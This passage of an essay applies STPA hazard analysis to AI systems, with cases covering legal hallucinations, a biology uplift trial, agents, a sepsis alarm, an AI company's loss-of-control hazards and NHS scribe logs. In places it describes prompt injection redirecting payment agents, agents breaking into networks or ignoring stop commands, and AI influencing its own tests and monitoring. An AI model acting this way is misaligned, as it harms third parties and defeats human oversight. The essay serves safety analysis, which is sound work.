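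The court could act without knowing the cause because its rule applies to what the brief contains. A commercial tracker of AI incidents accurately reported the lawyer's denial but still listed "generative artificial intelligence" as the AI system involved. A log with separate fields could record "brief cites two cases that don't exist" as certain and leave the cause open.

Trackers handle this doubt in different ways. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* counts suspected and confirmed cases together, and reached 100 in October. Combining them is reasonable for a barrister who wants to warn colleagues, but the total can't serve as a count of AI failures.

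### What the hazard is for a legal tool and for a fiction tool

"Tool cites a case that doesn't exist" is too narrow a hazard for a legal research tool, though a reasonable first attempt, because a brief can also misquote or misdescribe real cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who had to pay $2,500 over made-up quotations from real cases. When he learned of the error, he filed a correction that only deleted the quotation marks, so the brief still misdescribed the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

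A better version is "tool presents an authority as genuine support for a point when the authority doesn't exist or doesn't support it". The company that makes the tool can prevent much of this by looking up every citation before displaying an answer and showing the passage meant to support each claim. If the model invents a case and the lookup removes it, the failure mode has occurred without the hazard.

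A law firm would draw its boundary around its own staff and procedures as well as the tool, so its hazard would be "brief goes to court with a false or misdescribed authority". The tool's hazard is then one cause of the firm's hazard, along with a tired lawyer's bad memory and a colleague's old notes, just as the perception supplier's hazard is one cause of the carmaker's. The firm's hazard also covers briefs like the one in Nebraska.

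Suppose a novelist asks a writing tool for a courtroom scene, and the model invents a case, *Harcourt v. Bell*, and a quotation from the judge. The text could be identical to a false citation in a legal brief, but the scene's intended readers won't rely on it as law, and the novelist wants the tool to invent material.

"Tool invents a court case" is not a hazard for a fiction tool. In a worst-case environment, a lawyer could copy the scene into a brief, but a hazard under STPA must also be a state that designers want to prevent, and a fiction tool is meant to invent things. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard for the same reason, since flight can precede a disaster but an aircraft has to fly to be useful.

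The fiction tool still has hazards. If it writes a realistic story in which a living, named person commits a crime, readers may believe it and the person may lose a job. The company could list this hazard as "tool produces a false and damaging account of a real person that readers could take as fact". "Hallucination" would be a bad name for this hazard too, since the model may have written exactly what the user asked for.

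### A bioweapon attack and the novice biology trial

To attack people with a biological weapon, someone has to want to do it, get materials and equipment, do difficult laboratory work and then use the weapon. The only part of this that an AI developer controls is whether its system helps.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such help on beginners' laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, everyone worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from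 its genetic sequence. The staff gave safety training but no technical instruction, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

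Some results suggested that the models helped a little. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, access to models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

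The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, but far fewer did. They calculated that a trial with so few completions would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result still helps separate a hazard from a loss. With the classifiers off, participants could get technical help that a company might want to withhold from an attacker, and 73 of the 77 still didn't finish. Their work was also easier than a real attacker's, because Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Participants didn't have to acquire anything in secret or use the product against anyone.

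Tests on a computer showed a larger gain. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but much better answers on computer tests evidently need not lead to much more success in the laboratory. A company that used the computer result as its estimate of attacks would skip most of the steps between a correct answer and an attack.

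The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and developers have become more worried since. Anthropic classes a model as "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and as "CB-2" if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 and below CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

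In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. It gave only vetted people and organisations direct access to that model, and deployed Claude Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards. In an outside review, MCNAIR found no automated test for the higher threshold more recent than the one from May in the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

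These conclusions don't contradict the trial, because Anthropic was judging newer models and "could meaningfully help" is a weaker claim than "would succeed". Anthropic's thresholds also describe capabilities, and a model can have CB-1 capabilities without its product ever being in a hazardous state.

The hazard at the developer's boundary is that the system gives an unauthorised person substantial help with making a biological weapon. "Substantial" needs a definition, or it will be as vague as "unsafe". Anthropic's wording for CB-1 could be a starting point, but the developer would have to turn it into rules that its filters and reviewers can apply to individual conversations.

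This hazard can occur without an attack. If the system gives such help to a bored student who never uses it, the developer should still investigate.

A jailbreak may be one cause of that conversation, and a bioweapon attack is the loss the conversation might contribute to, so both would belong in the same branch of a safety case.

The bioweapon attack should stay on the developer's list of losses. Governments and laboratory suppliers also need it on theirs, because they control steps that the developer doesn't.

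### When an agent acts by itself

In the chatbot examples, the hazard leads to a loss only if a person files the brief or carries out the crime. An agent can take that last step itself. Galisai and colleagues note that jailbreaking an agent can lead to an unsafe action, not just the unsafe answer a chatbot would give.

The gap is shrinking most visibly in computer security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This puts it at OpenAI's "Critical" level. OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

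Suppose a company asks an AI agent to test the company's network, and the agent breaks into a hospital's network instead. Whether the break-in is a hazard or a loss depends on which losses the stakeholders have listed. If they listed "unauthorised access to somebody else's computers", the loss has already happened. If they listed only leaked records and interrupted treatment, the break-in is a hazard, and the loss may follow within seconds.

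An analyst can solve this by looking for an earlier state. "Agent is able to break into networks" is too early, because it is a capability, and one the company wants for the test. "Agent has internet access" may also be too early if the work requires it. "Agent can send commands to systems outside the network it was assigned to test" is better. That state may last for days before anything happens, the company can check for it, and the test doesn't need it.

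Designers can sometimes create a gap between hazard and loss where one is missing. In an invented example, an agent pays a company's invoices, one every two seconds. A fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent starts sending money to the wrong account. If staff need five minutes to notice and stop it, the agent will have made 150 payments. Here "agent pays an unverified account" is barely distinguishable from the loss of the money.

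The company could instead hold every payment to a new account for an hour. The hazard becomes "an unapproved payment to an unverified account is waiting to go out", and the staff have an hour to cancel all 150 payments. The hidden instruction is still the cause, and the agent makes the same mistake, but the company can now detect the hazard before it loses any money.

Some actions can't be delayed or undone. An agent that stabilises a power grid may have to act within a second, and leaked data can't be recovered. In such cases, the company has to limit what the agent can access and which commands it can issue, because the loss would occur before anyone could detect a wrong action.

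## Hazard lists from case studies of AI systems

Several groups of analysts have applied STPA to AI systems and published the hazards they identified. They deliberately followed the method and had a particular kind of product or company in mind. Compared with a general catalogue, their lists are therefore a fairer test of whether anyone can distinguish hazards from causes, failure modes and losses for AI systems.

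### A sepsis alarm, an insulin pump and an image generator

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, studied three systems:

- A Dutch hospital is developing an alarm for late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. A linear regression model estimates the likelihood of sepsis before doctors suspect it, and a clinician decides what to do.
- Researchers in Canada are developing an algorithm that sets insulin doses in an artificial pancreas. It uses reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error, and nobody approves the individual doses.
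- Filmmakers use text-to-image tools to draft storyboards. This case covers such tools in general.

Each case has three system boundaries, usually drawn around stages of development and use, and a separate hazard list for each boundary. The nine lists contain 28 hazards. Besides injury, the losses include privacy, money, reputation and, for the storyboards, creativity and diversity.

In the main text, Rismani and colleagues define a hazard as a system state or conditions "that could be a potential source of harm". The first half comes from STPA and the second from ISO/IEC Guide 51. The combined definition leaves out STPA's reference to a worst-case environment, and it covers almost anything that precedes an injury. Their example is a roofing job, where the hazard is the possibility of workers falling from a bare edge. Under Guide 51 the hazard would more naturally be the edge, and under STPA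 it would be a worker close to an unguarded edge.

The step-by-step guide in the supplement uses the plain STPA definition, which requires a system, an unsafe condition and a link to losses. The blended wording in the main text therefore probably did little damage to the lists, although someone who read only the main text could use it to justify nearly any entry.

The best entries are the two for the artificial pancreas in operation: it gives the patient a larger dose than needed at a given time, or it gives a smaller one. Both are states of the whole device that can injure someone and that its designers want to prevent. "Than needed" still has to be given a number, but an engineer can invert each hazard into a requirement and work on that. Under these two hazards, Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions, which are commands, or missing commands, that lead to a hazard. They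 then found seven groups of causes, including a broken glucose monitor, damaged tubing and a badly designed reward function (the score the algorithm learns to maximise). An analyst who started by asking what could go wrong with the AI might have listed the reward function as a hazard and left out the tubing.

The design-stage list repeats the same two hazards with "in simulation environment" added. This works less well because a simulated patient can't be hurt. An algorithm that learns by trial and error also has to try some bad doses, so the constraint "the model must not overdose in simulation" would forbid the training itself. The dangerous state at this stage is that the team approves a model that still overdoses.

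### Thirteen hazards for one alarm

The sepsis case has the longest lists. Here they are, slightly reworded:

| Boundary | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Data collection and processing | Training data breaks privacy rules; is unbalanced; is mislabelled; includes features that exist because a doctor already suspected sepsis; is too small |
| Model development and evaluation | Model performs below requirements; is not interpretable; team doesn't properly evaluate its performance; its interpretability; its privacy and fairness |
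| Clinical use | Physician misunderstands the output; wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics; diagnoses sepsis too late |

The fourth data entry is an example of what careful analysis at this level can find. If the data includes a test that doctors order only when they suspect sepsis, the model can learn to detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease. It would then look accurate in development but be useless for its purpose, which is to alert doctors before they suspect sepsis.

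Everything in the first row is a cause for the hospital, but under the railway standard's boundary rule, the same entries can be hazards for the team that prepares the data. Rismani and colleagues intend something similar, since they write that a hazard inside one boundary can propagate to losses defined in another.

But they link every hazard directly to the losses instead of to the hazard at the next boundary, so the analyst has to guess across several steps at once. They link unbalanced data to the death of a baby, but they link a dataset that is too small only to lost time and lost quality, even though either could produce a model that misses sepsis. Linking both entries to "model performs below requirements", which is linked to death, would have removed this difference.

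The three "team doesn't properly evaluate" entries are weaker because an untested model may be good, and a badly tested one becomes dangerous only when someone relies on it. "Hospital relies on a model whose performance nobody has checked" would describe a state, and the missing test would be one possible cause of it.

The clinical entries have a different problem, because two of them describe decisions. In the next step of the analysis, Rismani and colleagues list the physician's unsafe control actions, which include failing to diagnose a baby's sepsis or prescribe treatment for it, and doing so late. The unsafe action "physician diagnoses too late" then leads to the hazard "physician diagnoses too late", so the extra step adds nothing to the analysis.

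The hazards are that a baby with sepsis isn't getting treatment, or that a baby without sepsis is getting antibiotics, which have side effects. A late diagnosis and a pharmacy delay after a correct diagnosis are both causes of the first hazard. "Physician misunderstands the output" is also a cause rather than a hazard, since a physician can misread an alarm and still treat the baby correctly for other reasons.

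Rewriting the entries this way keeps a benefit that Rismani and colleagues see in analysing the whole system. They point out that an audit of the alarm alone could find its accuracy acceptable even though clinicians trust it too much or misread it. Analysts who start from the untreated baby and look for causes will also discover these problems with how clinicians use the alarm.

For the image generator, the separate lists show that reducing one hazard can cause another. Two hazards at the data stage are training data with harmful content and training data without diverse representation. Filters that are too weak cause the first, and filters that are too aggressive can cause the second. A team that listed only "harmful content" could therefore keep tightening the filters and record this as progress, even if the data became less diverse.

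Their guide for practitioners includes a fourth example, COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. One of its eight hazards, "the judge misuses the system", has no link to any loss and is hard to distinguish from the entry above it, "the judge misuses the prediction". Students will probably follow the example's format more closely than the definition, so the example should be corrected.

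### Hazards that repeat the loss

The opposite mistake is to write the hazard so close to the loss that nothing separates them. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, apply STPA to ethical principles, with transparency as their main example. They define a hazard state as one where no loss has occurred yet but one could follow. They then list eight losses and 11 hazards, including these:

| Loss | Hazard |
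|---|---|
| Loss of documentation about the data | Required documentation about the data not obtained |
| Loss of clear communication about the system's limits and risks | No communication about the system's limits and risks |
| Loss of the ability to explain a particular outcome | Explanations not provided |
| Loss of the ability to explain a particular outcome | Explanations are wrong |

In the first three rows, the loss has already happened by the time the hazard exists, which contradicts the paper's own definition of a hazard. Eight of the 11 hazards have this problem. The missing explanation appears a third time, as the unsafe action "the AI system does not explain the model/outputs".

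The fourth row is much better. A wrong explanation is a state the designers can look for. It also differs from a missing explanation, because users know when they haven't been given one.

The problem starts with the list of losses, because very few people value documentation for its own sake. Zhou and Chen's case study is of a system that shortlists job applicants. Applicants could lose a fair chance at the job, or the chance to challenge a wrong rejection. If those are the losses, "applicant is rejected and nobody can find out why" becomes a hazard, and the missing documentation becomes a cause. An auditor who only wants to know whether the documents exist could use Zhou and Chen's list unchanged, but it wouldn't help much in finding out how applicants are harmed.

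A hazard list can also be too short even when its entries are classified correctly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' group chats and flag bomb plots. The paper lists one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and one hazard, an unidentified bombing threat. The hazard is clearly distinct from the loss, and the agency can do something about it.

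However, an agent that flagged every conversation would never leave a threat unidentified, so it would satisfy the inverted hazard. Barrett and colleagues include managing false alarms among the system's control goals, but the list has no loss that a false alarm could lead to. Adding "innocent person is investigated or arrested" would supply one, and the second hazard would follow from it. The artificial pancreas has hazards in both directions for the same reason.

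### Eight hazards inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analyse a company that develops frontier models and lets AI agents write code for it internally. The company is generic, and they reconstructed it from public documents. They draw the system boundary around the whole organisation and list six losses:

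- L-1: intellectual property or proprietary information
- L-2: integrity regarding ethical standards or safety policies
- L-3: company reputation
- L-4: revenue or shareholder value
- L-5: regulatory compliance or legal standing
- L-6: human agency or control over internal infrastructure or code

None of these losses is harm to people outside the company. Carlucci and colleagues leave such harm for society to consider, as a "higher-level stakeholder", because they think mixing the two levels would blur the system boundary. But a loss can happen outside the boundary, like the deaths in the city near the nuclear plant. The omission may make little difference in practice, since they link all eight hazards to reputation, which a public disaster would also damage, but it would matter for a harm that nobody traced back to the company.

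The hazards are reworded below. The last column is a judgement of each hazard against the STPA criteria, and a question mark means another analyst could reasonably disagree.

| No. | Entry | Type |
|---|---|---|
| H-1 | AI system has permissions its task doesn't require | Hazard |
| H-2 | AI output enters the code or infrastructure without effective independent checks | Hazard |
| H-3 | Only automated components filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person | Cause |
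| H-4 | Safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy | Hazard? |
| H-5 | AI system is working on a problem beyond what anyone has validated it for | Hazard |
| H-6 | AI system acts faster than the oversight process can detect and intervene | Hazard? |
| H-7 | AI system influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to evaluate it | Cause? |
| H-8 | Deployment architecture creates dependencies that prevent safe rollback or shutdown | Cause |

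H-1 fits well. Suppose an agent assigned to correct a help page can also delete the customer database. Nothing has gone wrong yet, the company can check at any time whether the agent has this access, and the agent doesn't need it to correct the page. In a bad enough environment, for instance if the agent reads a page with a hidden instruction to delete the database, the company loses its customer data. H-1 is a more general form of the entry suggested earlier for the agent that tests a company's network. H-5 resembles "equipment operated beyond its limits" on the nuclear plant's list.

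H-3 describes a feedback path. STPA analysts look for missing or wrong feedback in the last step, when they ask why a controller made a bad decision, so it would normally be a cause. H-8 includes both a feature of the architecture and the state it produces.

Carlucci and colleagues could reply that the system is the whole company, including its monitoring arrangements and architecture. "Company whose staff see only filtered data" is then a state of the system, and so is "company whose agents have too many permissions". The company can prevent both, and either can lead to a loss.

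The reply correctly rules out the objection that H-3 and H-8 are mere component failures, but it would also admit entries that nobody wants. For example, having worn brakes is a state of the whole aircraft, and the airline can prevent it. An analyst can turn any cause inside the boundary into a state of the system by putting "system that has" in front of it.

A more useful check is to invert the entry into a requirement and ask whether the company could meet it while the same danger remained. Inverting H-3 gives "people must be able to see monitoring data that automated components haven't filtered". The company could comply by sending staff the raw logs. If its agents took 50,000 actions a day and the staff had time to read 500, 99% of the actions would go unread, and the staff might know less than they did with the filter. For H-8, the company could remove every technical dependency and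 still be unable to shut the agents down because nobody on the night shift had the authority to do it.

H-1 passes this check. Limiting an agent to the permissions it needs removes the danger from excess permissions, although the agent can still do harm with the permissions it keeps.

Both failing entries are easy to repair. Cutting the first half of H-8 leaves "company can't safely roll back or shut down the AI system", with the architecture and the night shift as causes. H-3 could become "AI system can do serious damage before anyone who could stop it finds out". H-6 describes much the same danger in terms of speed, so it could be merged into that entry, with filtered data and slow review as separate causes. The team that runs the monitoring could still keep the original H-3 on its own hazard list, at its own boundary.

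Carlucci and colleagues write that they haven't confirmed that any of the eight hazards occurs at a real company, and that other analysts could plausibly produce a different set from the same sources.

### Is loss of control a hazard or a loss?

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control inside a company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. This describes a hazard well, since the harm hasn't happened yet and may not happen. But they list loss of control over infrastructure and code as a loss (L-6).

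The hazards then restate much of the definition of the loss they lead to, L-6. Excess permissions (H-1) make the AI hard to constrain, filtered monitoring data (H-3) makes it hard to audit, and H-8 is the inability to reverse or halt it. H-6 is the failure to do any of this in time. All the hazards except H-5 link to L-6, but some of these links add little information. For example, the link from being unable to shut the system down to losing control of it is nearly a repetition.

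This confusion predates their list. Barrett and colleagues describe two views in the literature. They attribute to Gomez the view that losing control over an AI is itself a psychological harm, which people need to prevent whatever else follows. In the other view, which they call more common, loss of control leads to a hazardous state, and the harm comes afterwards. Read literally, this view makes loss of control a cause of the hazard.

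STPA allows the first view because stakeholders choose the losses, and analysts can't tell them what to value. A company's executives may well find losing control of their own code unacceptable, even if nothing else happens.

Whether a list classifies loss of control as a loss or a hazard affects how a company reports incidents. Suppose a company's AI agents ignore a stop command for 40 minutes, change nothing important, and then stop. The company has had an accident if loss of control is a loss, and a near miss, which still calls for a review, if it is a hazard. Staff can act on either classification, but if the list supports both, one department can report the incident as an accident and another as a near miss.

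Duration can distinguish the hazard from the loss. Carlucci and colleagues note that some researchers use the term only for a permanent loss of oversight, while others include temporary deviations. A company could enter "staff can't halt or reverse the agents' changes in time" as a hazard, which would cover the 40 minutes, and "company permanently loses control of its infrastructure" as a loss. The link between them would then be meaningful, because the company can work on recovering from the hazard before it becomes the loss.

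### Clinical hazard logs in England

In England, separating hazards from causes is part of a legal regime for health software. According to *UK Core Hazard Log*, the standard DCB0129 applies to organisations that build the software, and DCB0160 applies to the care organisations that deploy and use it. Both standards have a basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012 and call for a hazard log.

The hazard log described in *Clinical Safety Case Report* separates hazards, causes and losses. The log is for a digital care plan, which isn't an AI product, and has separate columns for the name and description of the hazard, its potential causes, its potential impact on patient safety and its initial rating. The team filled in the columns after a workshop built around "what if?" questions about the care plan.

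AI now appears in these logs mostly as ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists output errors, outages, failed integration with other software and lost data as "technical risks". It lists missing critical information, incorrect information or context, and delayed outputs separately, as "clinical hazards".

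Under this scheme, a hallucination is an output error and therefore a cause, and the hazard is the incorrect information that results. *Use and adoption of AI ambient scribes in general practice*, which advises family doctors, describes hazards more loosely as potential sources of harm that may affect a patient. That description is broad enough to include hallucination itself, but its examples fit the same scheme. They are missing key information, delayed outputs and incorrect information, which all describe what the clinician receives rather than what the model did.

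The guidance from NHS England and the family doctors' advice set out what to write in a hazard list, but they don't show where hospitals actually put hallucination. NHS England says its example templates for AI scribes are still in development.

Ben Jeeves, a clinical safety officer at T-Pro, which supplies such tools, describes the sequence. A tool may record a test result that nobody discussed or add a drug that nobody prescribed. Staff may then copy the false detail into referral letters and discharge summaries, which can lead to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. In one reported case, an AI tool produced a set of false diagnoses for a man, who was then invited to a diabetes screening he didn't need.

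Jeeves also separates hallucinations, which have no basis in the conversation, from confabulations, where the tool infers too much from a real detail. For example, the tool might record that a patient smokes because the patient has a chronic cough. An engineer may need different fixes for the two, but the hazard to the patient in both cases is a false statement in the record, so the distinction belongs in the causes column.

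One of the most critical safeguards, according to Jeeves, is that a clinician approves each note. This puts a useful gap between the failure mode and the hazard, like the lookup that removes an invented court case before a lawyer sees it. It also means that the supplier and the hospital need different entries. Here is how they might record one danger, in an invented example:

| Column | Supplier's log (DCB0129) | Hospital's log (DCB0160) |
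|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Draft note lists a drug the patient doesn't take | Approved record lists a drug the patient doesn't take |
| Causes | Hallucination; misheard drug name; audio from another patient | Clinician approves a wrong draft; clinician types the wrong drug; old record was never corrected |
| Impact on the patient | Harmful drug combination, or a needed drug withheld | The same |
| Control | Tool shows the words in the transcript that support each drug | Clinician checks every drug with the patient before approving |

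The supplier's hazard appears as one of the causes in the hospital's entry. That entry also covers mistakes that don't involve AI. This fits Jeeves's remark that clinicians have always left things out of notes, and that their reasons for doing so also belong in the log for an AI tool. A hospital that entered "hallucination" as the hazard would have nowhere to record the clinician's typing error and couldn't tell whether the scribe had made its records better or worse.

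"Incorrect information" is still too broad to be a finished entry. It covers both a misspelled street name and a missing allergy, which would get very different ratings. NHS England presumably means it as a heading for each hospital to fill in. A hospital that copied it unchanged would have correctly listed a hazard rather than a cause or a loss, but the entry would be of little use.

Separate columns also don't guarantee that people fill them in the same way. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) reports wide variation in how people interpret two terms in NHS England's template, "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". Safehand bases this on more than 25 training courses a year. It has a commercial interest because it sells courses, but the claim is plausible. One team might rate an AI scribe's errors as if nobody read the notes, and another might assume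 that clinicians already catch most of them. Their ratings would not be comparable, even though both teams had classified the hazard correctly.

### From a better list to fewer injuries

The case studies are good evidence that typed lists are feasible for AI. The lead analyst on the storyboard case needed about 10 to 12 hours for each of its three boundaries, so one person could finish all three in about a week, not counting the earlier interviews and workshop. The method could be applied to a simple statistical model, a learning algorithm and a whole company. Errors in the entries occur mainly in three situations: early in development, when the losses are far away; when a person's decision is the last step before the harm; and when stakeholders value something abstract, such as transparency or control.

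None of these studies could show whether such a list prevents harm. The sepsis alarm was running in the background without clinicians using it, the insulin algorithm was still at the research stage, the AI company was generic, and the intelligence agency was imaginary. In each case, the people who chose the method also wrote the list and judged the result, and no second team analysed the same system with an ordinary mixed list.

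A clinical scribe would be a good place to test a typed log, because hospitals produce notes in very large numbers. Suppose wrong notes injure one patient for every 10,000 notes, and a typed log led to changes that halved this rate. A trial would need about 470,000 notes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the trial instead counted approved notes with false statements, and the log led to changes that halved these from one in 100, about 4,700 notes in each group would be enough. A real trial would need more notes in both cases, because it would have to assign whole clinics rather than single notes, but the hundredfold difference would remain.

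Counting hazards therefore takes far less work than counting injuries. To count them, the researchers would have to define the hazard before the trial began, precisely enough for two people reading the same note to agree on whether it had occurred.

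## Interviews and experiments on writing hazards

The analysts in these case studies knew STPA and still put some causes and losses on their hazard lists. The evidence on how often other people do this is indirect. Researchers have interviewed practitioners, given students rival methods, asked analysts to repeat their own work, and compared language models with experts. None of these researchers counted how many entries on a hazard list were really causes, failure modes or losses.

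### What practitioners find easy

Before leading the work on the sepsis alarm and the insulin pump, Shalaleh Rismani worked with Shelby and other colleagues to interview 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each of two methods, STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), using examples from outside AI. In FMEA, engineers list what each part or step has to do, ask how it could go wrong, and score each failure mode for severity, likelihood and ease of detection. Participants then talked through how they would apply both methods to a system they had assessed before.

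Participants were good at naming failure modes. One example was a chatbot that responds unfavourably to postcodes it associates with poorer people. If the system is the whole chatbot, this is arguably a hazard, because the designers can prevent such answers and the answers could lose somebody a loan or a job. The participant was right to list it as a failure mode, since FMEA is a method for identifying failure modes. But someone who later copied the entry into a hazard log would have to notice that the label should change.

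The published comments on STPA contain much less about hazards. Participants liked starting from stakeholders and losses, but found it hard to decide where the system ends. Some would have analysed the company's internal processes, and others how people use the product. This probably leads to mislabeled entries, since an entry's type depends on where the system boundary is drawn.

A product manager told the interviewer that sociologists tend to think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure. A team of both could easily list losses and failure modes and leave out the hazards in between. Rismani and colleagues call for separate taxonomies of harm, failure and hazard for AI.

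The interviewees gave their first impressions. They had no safety training, and most worked at large multinational companies. None of them wrote a hazard list during the interviews, so the interviews don't measure how many entries they would have gotten wrong.

### Twenty-one students and three methods

For *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and the aircraft collision warning device TCAS. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

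| Method | Share of all requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements, but it also took the longest. Per minute, its lead over FMEA shrinks from 36% to about 10%.

The first column adds up to 100% because it gives each method's share of everything the students wrote down, rather than of a correct list drawn up by experts. A group could therefore have improved its score by writing useless requirements. The counts also come from only nine group reports, three for each method.

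Abdulkhaleq and Wagner didn't mark the hazards that led to the requirements. They describe the top of a fault tree as a known hazard, failure or accident, so a student could confuse all three and still draw an acceptable tree. The experiment tests STPA only as a whole, as do the comparisons that Leveson and Thomas cite.

### Do analysts agree?

Carlucci and colleagues expected that other analysts might find different hazards in the same AI company. Experiments on related methods suggest that even the same analyst may get different results when repeating an analysis.

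In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) examined STPA and two other methods that treat people and technology as one system. They tested whether analysts were consistent with themselves and whether their results matched a reference analysis. This kind of scoring counts predicted risks that appear in the reference as hits, other predicted risks as false alarms, and overlooked reference risks as misses. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them.

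A short list of system-level hazards might be easier to reproduce than a full set of predicted risks, but consistency can hide mislabeling. An analyst who mislabels "brake failure" as a hazard on both occasions is consistent, and the entry even counts as a hit if the reference analysis includes brake failure anywhere among its risks.

In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods with a benchmark analysis and found that STPA had the highest hit rate. But each method had a single analyst, so the difference may have come from the analysts.

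Dallat, Salmon and Goode report in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* that one of the methods in the Hulme study had high validity when they pooled participants' analyses. Pooling reduces omissions because one person can fill another's gaps, but it can also increase the share of mislabeled entries. Suppose five analysts all list the same six hazards, and each adds four causes that nobody else lists. Each list is 60% hazards. The pooled list has six hazards and 20 causes, so it is 23% hazards.

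Evidence is also scarce for systems methods other than STPA. In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, Salmon, Read and colleagues describe a general lack of evidence that systems methods in their field are reliable and valid.

### Language models with the hazards filled in

Early studies of ChatGPT and STPA rated about half or less of ChatGPT's output correct. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report much better results with GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. They gave the model the losses, the hazards and a diagram of the aircraft braking system from Leveson and Thomas's handbook. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 of its 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of its 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful.

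The second figure is too high. The prompt also included hazards from other systems in the handbook, such as a satellite and a nuclear plant, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios led to one of these hazards. In one, a satellite communication error prevents the collection of scientific data. The annotators accepted all 22, although Raeisdanaei and colleagues define a scenario as incorrect if it doesn't concern the system or its environment. Rejecting all 22 would reduce the score from 98% to 54%.

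The first five scenarios in the paper all describe a malfunction, an error or a failure, such as a structural failure of the wing. Five examples are too few to establish a pattern, but these are the kind of single-factor causes Leveson and Thomas warn about. GPT-4o put them in the correct column only because the prompt asked for loss scenarios.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues also asked GPT-4o which hazards could lead to which losses, and compared its answers with the handbook's for 75 pairs. GPT-4o found every link in the handbook but added others. For the nuclear plant, the handbook links 11 of the 16 possible pairs, and GPT-4o linked 14. Some of the extra links across the five systems were reasonable. In a radiation therapy example, the handbook probably should link unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to physical injury of a non-patient, but doesn't. But when a model links almost every hazard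 to every loss, the links are less useful for spotting an entry that doesn't belong.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also reports success at this later stage. It found language models effective at working through a checklist of ways a control action could be unsafe. This task is easier to specify than the open question of what the hazards are.

The largest comparison with experts uses the car industry's definitions. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial ISO 26262 analyses, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Nine language models received the failure mode, the vehicle-level hazard and the traffic situation, and had to describe the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. Another language model scored their answers against the experts' versions. The models identified the people at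 risk almost perfectly, but the best score for the causal chain was 0.2 out of 1.

Some of that gap may come from how much detail the experts included. In one case, the expert wrote that the car produced drive force on a downhill road and hit a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model wrote that the car accelerated on a straight road and hit the vehicle ahead. Wu and colleagues treat the missing slope and distance as a serious omission because both affect whether the driver can avoid the crash. But the scenario printed in the paper doesn't mention a slope.

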